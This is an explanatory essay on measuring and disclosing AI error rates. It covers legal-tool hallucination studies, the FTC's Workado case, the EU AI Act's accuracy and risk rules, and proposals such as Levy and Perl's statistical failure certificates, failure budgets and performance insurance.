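Some companies that sell AI tools to lawyers had made similar promises. Their tools look up legal documents before answering, and they said this eliminated hallucinations or guaranteed "hallucination-free" citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 questions in spring 2024 and graded the answers by hand. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

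Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17 percent of the questions, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool did so on 33 percent. But Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62 percent of the questions, compared with 18 percent for Lexis+ AI. Nearly half of its remaining answers therefore contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's.

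A promise of "hallucination-free" citations might mean only that the cited cases exist. The Westlaw tool cited a real Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court held, an error that a search for invented cases would miss. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should check whether the cited authority supports the claim in the relevant jurisdiction and on the relevant date.

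The Stanford-led team chose many difficult questions. More than a third concerned law that varied by place or had changed over time, and about a tenth contained a deliberate mistake. The overall rates may therefore not match a lawyer's everyday experience, although the tools also hallucinated often on general research questions. The sample of about 200 questions also leaves room for random error, so a measured rate of 17 percent is consistent with a true rate of roughly 12 to 22 percent.

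These results are out of date because the companies have since changed their products. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) reports a test of three other legal tools and ChatGPT on 200 American legal research questions. The legal tools got 78 to 81 percent right, ChatGPT with web search got 80 percent, and a group of lawyers got 69 percent, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). LLRX also describes a randomised trial in which law students using a tool that looked up documents made about as many hallucination errors as students without AI, and worked much faster.

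Even a newer system's error rate can look very low or fairly high depending on whether testers count claims or answers. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested GPT-5 with a keyword search on questions about the EU's data protection law. They found that 1.5 percent of its claims were wrong or unsupported, but the average answer made about 18 claims, and 20.1 percent of answers contained at least one such error.

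The choice of which event to count can reverse a ranking. With a different search method, GPT-5 gave at least one wrong or unsupported claim in 36.2 percent of answers, the second-worst result of the eight systems tested. When Das and colleagues counted only claims that the evidence contradicted, its rate was 5.3 percent, the lowest of the eight. But the narrower count isn't entirely reliable. On a set of civil law questions, it gave a higher rate than the broader count for the keyword version of GPT-5, which can't happen if both counts rest on the same judgements.

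### Workado and the wrong test population

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was more than 98 percent accurate on all types of text, according to the Federal Register (2025). In April 2025 the FTC, the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, alleged that Workado had trained or adjusted the underlying model only to classify academic writing. In independent tests on general content, the tool was right 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The FTC later approved a final order that forbids Workado from advertising its detectors' accuracy without competent and reliable evidence.

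The tool might have been much more accurate on academic writing. If so, the 98 percent claim should have specified the kind of text it described. But even a correct accuracy figure can mislead a teacher. Suppose 50 of 1,000 essays are AI-written and a detector is 98 percent accurate on both kinds. It flags 49 of the AI-written essays and 19 of the human-written ones, so 28 percent of the flagged students are innocent. At 53 percent accuracy, it would flag about 447 human-written essays. A school needs to know the rate of false accusations, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

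### What the EU AI Act requires

The FTC and Texas cases dealt with claims that companies had chosen to make. Article 15(3) of the EU's AI Act will instead require providers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy levels, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for the organisations that use the systems.

Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of accuracy that users can expect and against which the provider has tested the system, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. They must describe foreseeable uses and misuses that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must also cover the system's performance for particular groups of people and relevant information about the training and test data. A provider in Workado's position would have had to disclose that its model might perform poorly on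 text other than academic writing.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to apply on August 2, 2026 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and on August 2, 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A 2026 amendment postponed these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively.

Many of the products described here may also fall outside the rules. A legal research tool is high-risk when a judge uses it but not when a law firm does. Software like Pieces' would be high-risk only if it counted as a medical device, or part of one, that needs outside certification. Even where the two articles apply, they let the provider choose the metric and don't expressly require a sample size, margin of error or breakdown by severity.

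### The contents of a usable disclosure

A buyer needs enough information to estimate how much harm the product would do in their own setting. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) separates three questions about errors in legal AI: how often they happen, how serious they are, and how likely someone is to catch them in time. Existing studies mostly measure how often errors happen.

A disclosure should therefore begin by defining the event it counts and grading its severity. A hospital summary that gives the wrong birthday and one that invents a drug allergy both contain a false statement, but only the second is likely to hurt somebody. The disclosure should count omissions separately, because a summary that leaves out a real allergy may contain nothing false. Omissions are also harder to catch. Williams points out that a reviewer can find what is missing only by redoing the work. In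 *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Gaudet-Blavignac and Lovis (2026) set out to take an engineering method for ranking failures and adapt it to AI-written clinical summaries. The adapted method could provide the common scale that Pieces said was missing.

The denominator of an error rate should be the unit people rely on, usually a whole summary or answer. Developers should also disclose where the test cases came from, who graded them and whether the grader saw every case or only the flagged ones. A random sample from ordinary use is best for predicting harm, while hard cases are better for finding weaknesses.

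The number of cases and a margin of error show how reliable the rate is. Rates for subgroups show who bears the risk, and they can differ widely. LLRX reports a test in which models hallucinated on 45 percent of legal questions set in Los Angeles and 61 percent of the same questions set in Sydney. Das and colleagues found that models generally hallucinated less on questions typical of legal experts than on those typical of citizens, who are less able to spot hallucinations.

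The model version and test date are necessary because newer models aren't always better. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that citation hallucinations did not decline consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. The facts can also change, so a legal tool that was right in May may be wrong in July if a court has since overruled a case.

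### One claim rewritten

Pieces' 2023 announcement described "a very low hallucination rate of <.001". A usable version might read as follows, with invented numbers:

> We count a severe hallucination when a summary contains a false statement that could cause death, lasting injury or extra treatment if staff acted on it. Physicians read 20,000 randomly chosen summaries that version 4.2 wrote at five hospitals between January and March 2026, before staff corrected them. They found 12 severe hallucinations, or 6 per 10,000 summaries (95% range: 3 to 10). Among 2,000 summaries for children, they found 3, or 15 per 10,000 (95% range: 3 to 44). Across all 20,000 summaries, they also found 30 equally serious omissions, or 15 per 10,000 (95% range: 10 to 21). We will repeat the test after each major update and at least once a year.

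A hospital can use this version, although it sounds worse than the original. A hospital that produces 200,000 summaries a year should expect about 120 severe hallucinations and 300 serious omissions. It can also see that the figure for children is too uncertain to rely on, and ask for a larger test before using the product on a children's ward.

If the physicians had found no severe hallucinations in the 20,000 summaries, the company could have claimed a rate below 15 per 100,000, but it would have had no basis for claiming a rate below 1 per 100,000.

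### Whether disclosure would help

Most doctors and nurses will never read such a paragraph, and those who do may become less careful. A nurse who reads 20 summaries a shift would see a severe hallucination about once every 83 shifts, which is too rare to keep anyone alert. Instructions to check everything don't solve this. Williams describes a law firm where a lawyer filed invented material despite a written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output. The better audience is the hospital's purchasing committee, which can protect thousands of patients, including those whose nurses never see the figure, by rejecting a product or demanding an automatic check of allergies against the patient's record.

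A committee still depends on the vendor's choice of test. If a company runs twenty tests of 200 questions on a system with a true error rate of 5 percent, the lowest error rate it measures will typically be about 2.5 percent. Vendors can also avoid tests they don't control. The market leaders were missing from Vals AI's legal research report, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) adds that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results published.

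Magesh and colleagues guarded against selective reporting by registering their questions before they ran the test. Regulators could require vendors to do the same and to publish the results for every registered question. An independent tester should also keep some questions secret, so that developers can't train their models on the answers. Such testing would be expensive where experts have to grade the models' responses by hand, so it makes most sense for products that can cause serious harm.

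Companies may also use disclosure to defend themselves against liability, as they already do with general warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes. A precise rate could be a stronger defence, because the vendor can argue that the hospital knew the risk and bought the product anyway. Some of the responsibility should shift to a hospital that ignores a clear figure. Mock jurors were lenient towards a radiologist who used an error-prone AI tool, but that is no reason to excuse the tool's maker. Disclosure should therefore count as evidence of what the vendor knew, without limiting an injured patient's right to sue.

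An honest vendor that discloses 6 severe hallucinations per 10,000 summaries will lose customers to a rival that advertises fewer than 1 in 100,000 on weak evidence. Cases like those against Pieces and Workado can protect careful companies as well as their customers, provided that regulators pursue unsupported claims and not accurate but unflattering ones.

Disclosure is least useful to people who didn't choose the product. The Texas agreement requires Pieces to inform its hospital customers, but not their patients. The AI Act likewise requires instructions for the organisations that use a system. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, providers must also put these instructions in a public EU database, so a rejected job applicant could look up the accuracy of the software that screened her. That requirement doesn't cover AI in medical devices.

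A patient who did find the rate could do little with it, since she couldn't tell from 6 in 10,000 whether her own summary was wrong. But she might notice if it listed an allergy she doesn't have. Letting patients read and correct their summaries could protect them better than giving them the error rate.

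## The EU AI Act and proposals for a numerical limit

A hospital that knows its software makes 6 severe errors in every 10,000 summaries still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. For systems classed as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, the supplier makes that decision first, and the Act sets no maximum error rate.

### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 requires providers to manage risk throughout the product's life. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. The residual risk, which is the risk that remains after those measures, must be "judged to be acceptable" both for each hazard and for the system as a whole (European Commission, *Article 9*).

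That phrase leaves out who judges. In practice the provider judges first, because it runs the risk management system, though national authorities can later disagree. Paragraph 8 comes closest to a numerical limit. Providers must test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, so they can't choose a threshold after seeing the results. But one maker of dosing software could set a limit of 1 wrong dose in 1,000 and another 1 in 100,000, and both would have defined a threshold in advance.

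Providers must also use design to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible". On its own, this could require any precaution, however expensive, but paragraph 3 limits Article 9 to risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. A provider might argue that a language model's few remaining hallucinations fall outside the article because nobody can reasonably remove them, but this argument is weak if the model could have declined to answer.

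### Standards without a number

EU product laws usually set out broad requirements and leave the details to harmonised standards. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an online briefing updated in October 2026. By then they had published only one standard, on quality management.

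*AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Providers must also consider the state of the art, which the draft defines as what is currently and generally accepted as good practice. A large company could therefore help set the standard by which it is judged, as Goldman warned after the *Walters* case.

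The draft has separate processes for setting criteria for individual risks and for the overall risk. This is useful because small risks add up. Fifty hazards that each injure one user in a million would together injure about one in 20,000. The text may still change, since the German public enquiry closed only on November 11, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

Another planned standard will cover accuracy and robustness. It probably won't contain a limit either, because European standard-setters typically avoid hard value judgements, as *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) points out. They have good reason to, since a committee of technical experts has no mandate to decide how many people a product may hurt. But a standard without a limit can still influence that decision by determining what evidence a provider needs. The public therefore has an interest in how the committees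 work. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about the process, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Official guidance doesn't fill the gap. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk, and leave the requirements for such systems to later guidelines. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds that the Commission has presented no specific method for calculating risk since its 2021 impact assessment.

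For general-purpose models, the Commission hasn't yet requested any standards and points developers to a voluntary code of practice. Under the code's Commitment 4, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories specify criteria for accepting "systemic" risks and use them to decide whether to proceed with a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers choose the acceptable level themselves but must set it in advance, so that they can't relax it when a release is near. The code is aimed at large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons, and it doesn't limit how often a chatbot may get a dose wrong.

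### Levy and Perl's two stages

Under Article 9 of the AI Act, the provider both sets the threshold and tests against it. Natan Levy and Gadi Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, want to separate these jobs and have a public authority choose the numerical threshold.

In the first stage, the authority publishes an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a range of inputs, ε, within which the system has to work reliably. The range might cover changes in lighting for a camera or changes in wording for a chatbot. Engineers can't derive δ from test data. Levy and Perl compare it to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in return for faster travel.

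In the second stage, the developer runs a statistical test that needs no access to the system's internal workings. For a system that recognises objects in images, the steps are:

1. Draw random images from one category, such as pedestrians, and keep those that the system classifies correctly.
2. Create many random variations of each image, all within ε.
3. Run the variations through the system and record the highest confidence score that any wrong answer receives.
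4. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a mathematical transformation and check again.
5. Use the curve to calculate how likely a variation is to push a wrong answer's score past the threshold for a misclassification.
6. Average the results for all the images and add a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

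The system passes if the final figure is no higher than δ. After a significant update, the developer has to repeat the test with the same δ and ε. A regulator or rival could also repeat the test and show that the certificate was wrong, whereas a provider's statement that it judged the risk acceptable is hard to disprove.

Levy and Perl suggest that a certified failure rate could become a legal benchmark, but they leave open how it would affect liability. If courts accepted the certificate as a defence, the authority that chose δ would in effect have decided that people injured by failures within the limit must bear their own losses, much as people injured by the rabies vaccine do under comment k.

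### The braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an automatic emergency braking system that uses a camera to detect pedestrians. They borrow the aviation limit of one failure per billion operating hours and divide it among three causes of failure: glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the sensor. Each cause counts in proportion to how often it occurs:

total risk ≈ sum of (share of driving time × failure probability in that condition) ≤ δ

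Suppose noise is always present, glare affects 5 percent of driving time and scratches affect 1 percent. The authority could then allow failure probabilities of 0.4 in a billion for noise, 8 in a billion for glare and 20 in a billion for scratches. Weighted by driving time, these come to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in a billion, which add up to the limit of 1 in a billion. If the system failed only the glare test, its developer would know to fix how it handles glare.

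Levy and Perl describe this procedure but report no measurements. They call it a proof of concept and leave certification of a real system to future work.

### What the certificate would miss

The test begins with images that the system already classifies correctly, so it leaves out ordinary errors. Suppose the system fails to recognise 20 of 1,000 pedestrians. The developer would set those 20 images aside and test variations of the other 980. Even if none of the variations caused a failure, the system would still miss 2 percent of pedestrians. The certificate would show that small disturbances rarely turn right answers into wrong ones, but it would not set a limit on the system's overall failure rate.

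Assuming a bell curve can also hide rare failures. Suppose the wrong answers' scores for one image average 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the system makes a mistake when such a score exceeds 0.50. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so a bell curve puts the chance of exceeding it at about one in a billion. A developer could calculate this figure from 1,000 variations of the image without seeing a failure. But if a particular angle of glare makes the system fail in 1 variation in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 1 percent chance of including it. The true failure rate would then be about 10,000 times the calculated one. Levy and Perl acknowledge that their sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness like this.

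They cite experiments in which the method came close to exact counts. In one, on language models with random typing errors, the estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the true figure, even though the scores weren't normally distributed. An error of about 1 in 600 is small enough for many purposes, but it is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

The example also turns a limit per hour into a limit per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If every image showed a pedestrian and each had an independent one in a billion chance of failure, the system would fail about once in 9,300 hours rather than once in a billion hours. Missing a pedestrian in one image may not matter, because the next image arrives a thirtieth of a second later, but a long run of misses could kill someone. Applying an hourly limit therefore requires knowing how failures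 cluster in time, which the test doesn't measure.

### How many trials a limit needs

Levy and Perl say that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but they don't give the result for a failure rate of one in a billion, which would require far more samples than developers could collect.

A simpler test is available in the best case, when no trial fails. The rule of three, adjusted from 95 to 99 percent confidence, requires about 4.6/p independent trials to show that the failure rate is below p. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 4.6/(2t²) trials for a margin of error t. The estimate plus the margin can't exceed the limit, so t can't be larger than the limit.

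| Limit | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed with Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,000 | 23 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

At 1,000 images a second, 4.6 billion trials would take 53 days and 2.3 × 10¹⁸ would take about 73 million years. With a more realistic sample of 10,000 images, Hoeffding's margin would be about 1.5 percent, so the developer couldn't certify a lower failure rate, however good the system was. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many trials because it allows for the widest possible spread of results, while the simpler test uses the fact that nothing failed.

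Even 4.6 billion trials would be hard to arrange, because they have to be independent. Billions of variations of the same 1,000 photographs would still show only 1,000 street scenes. If the limit applies to each hour of driving, a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year would need about 15 years to complete the test, and the public would be part of it. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 6.6 billion hours.

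Looser limits are practical to test for a well-defined task. The chatbot company in the opening example, which harms someone with 1 answer in 100,000, produces 460,000 answers in little more than an hour. Physicians would need about 7,700 hours to check them at a minute each. That is expensive, but a large company could afford it for questions about medicine doses. An authority that wants an enforceable limit should therefore choose one that can be tested, instead of copying a figure that aviation engineers calculate from the failure rates of parts.

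### Alternatives to a fixed limit

A fixed limit is only one way to control an accepted failure rate. The alternatives differ in who chooses the number and who is left with the harm:

| Approach | Who sets the number | Who bears the remaining harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | A public authority | People harmed, unless they can sue |
| Failure budget | The company that deploys the system | Its customers and the people it makes decisions about |
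| Comparison with the system replaced | Whoever chooses the comparison | The public, though perhaps different people from before |
| Duty to keep lowering the rate | Nobody in advance; a regulator or court judges each missing precaution | People harmed despite the required precautions |
| Performance insurance | The insurer and its customer | The insurer covers some of the customer's losses; other people may get nothing |

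A fixed limit works badly for general-purpose models because nobody can list everything people will ask them. Levy and Perl admit that their method fits images better than text and covers random disturbances but not deliberate attacks. Some chatbot users deliberately look for weaknesses. The certificate also stops applying when a system receives inputs outside the tested range, as a popular chatbot constantly does. An authority could still set limits for particular tasks, such as answering questions about doses, and test the same model against each.

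### Failure budgets

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes that companies set a failure budget for each use of a language model, measured in weighted failures per 1,000 requests. The budget would be 1 for credit decisions and medical triage, 5 for customer service, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity failure as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as half.

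In Bajaj's example, a credit assistant handles 100,000 requests in a month and has one critical and one high-severity failure. Weighted by severity, these count as 5 failures, or 0.05 per 1,000 requests. Bajaj reports that this uses 50 percent of the budget and triggers a warning, but the formula gives 5 percent, which Bajaj's own scale rates as healthy. Under the same formula, a medical triage tool with the same number of requests could have 33 critical failures a month and stay within budget.

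The main weakness is that a critical failure counts only six times as much as a low-severity one, whereas the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures is a million times stricter than its limit for minor ones. A separate limit for each level of severity would prevent a company from offsetting a death by making a few less spelling mistakes.

A budget also counts only the failures that someone notices, so a company could stay within it by not looking very hard for them. Bajaj examined 36 public incidents and classed 53 percent as silent, meaning they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. These incidents aren't a random sample, so the share may differ for failures in general.

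Budgets suit a company that uses a model for one job. The developer of a general chatbot would have to decide which budget applies to each conversation, because the same model may answer a pub quiz question and then a question about an overdose. Software could sort the conversations, but it would mistakenly put some dangerous questions under the loosest budget.

### Comparison with the system replaced

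Waymo defends its crash rate by comparing its cars with human drivers, and developers can make similar arguments for other AI systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) discusses such comparisons as part of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. When testers have no reliable set of right answers, they can argue that the new system is "no worse than baseline". But Lee and colleagues point out that many of the human or automated systems used as baselines were never formally certified. A new product could therefore inherit a failure rate that no one approved.

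A general-purpose model replaces several sources of help, so its failure rate has no single baseline. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot about a dose and it gets 1 answer in 1,000 wrong, giving 10 wrong answers. Without it, 2,000 of them would have phoned a pharmacist who is wrong once in 10,000 times, and 8,000 would have used a web search that misleads them once in 100 times. That would have produced about 80 wrong answers, so the chatbot prevents about 70. But the 2,000 people who would have phoned a pharmacist now face ten times the risk. The developer could report a great success or a failure, depending on whether it compares the chatbot with web searches or with pharmacists.

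The comparison also becomes outdated if the model changes. Lee and colleagues note that many companies build products on models that another company maintains and can update without notice. In March, a hospital might show that its tool is safer than the old procedure, but by June the tool might be running on a different model.

### A duty to keep lowering the rate

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they can leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefit. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* uses this principle to interpret the Act's idea of acceptable residual risk. Suppose a safeguard costs $150,000 and would prevent $100,000 of expected harm. A company that skips it would not be negligent under the Hand formula, but it would probably break the British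 rule, because the cost is only one and a half times the benefit.

This duty needs no fixed number, and it becomes stricter as technology improves. Once researchers show that having a model answer each question twice removes most of its wrong answers, a developer has to adopt the check or explain why it costs too much. The duty also fits Helmreich and Pritchard's idea that due care means continuing to try. But it gives no standard for deciding when a product is too dangerous to sell. Harm can also grow while the failure rate falls. A company that halves its product's failure rate while use triples will injure 50 percent more people.

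A general-purpose model has many failure rates, and an update can raise some while lowering others, as OpenAI's October 2025 update of GPT-5 did. A duty to lower "the" failure rate gives no guidance on harder trade-offs, such as giving fewer wrong medical answers but more often refusing to answer people who have no doctor.

### Insurance against poor performance

Performance insurance pays when a system's results fall below a level agreed in the contract. Suppose a hospital buys software that should make no more than 6 severe errors per 10,000 summaries, or 120 in a year with 200,000 summaries. The policy pays $5,000 for each severe error beyond 120. If an update raises the year's total to 200, the hospital receives $400,000 for the 80 extra errors.

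Even if the software's true error rate never changed, about half of all years would have more than 120 errors by chance, so an insurer that didn't want to pay for bad luck would start payments nearer 145. It would also want to test the software before setting a price, and it would lose money if the test was too generous. A provider that judges its own residual risk under Article 9 has no such reason to be strict.

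The payment goes to the hospital, however, not to the patients. The policy treats the first 120 errors as normal performance, and someone injured by one of the errors beyond that number would still have to sue. A liability policy, which pays the claims of injured people, would do more for patients, but only if the law gave them a claim.

Insurers could cover a general-purpose model for one defined use, such as summarising hospital records, but they would struggle to agree on a single level of performance for everything it does. Insurance also works best when losses are independent, as with house fires in different cities. Thousands of companies may rely on the same model, so one bad update could push its performance below the agreed level and lead to claims from all of them at once.
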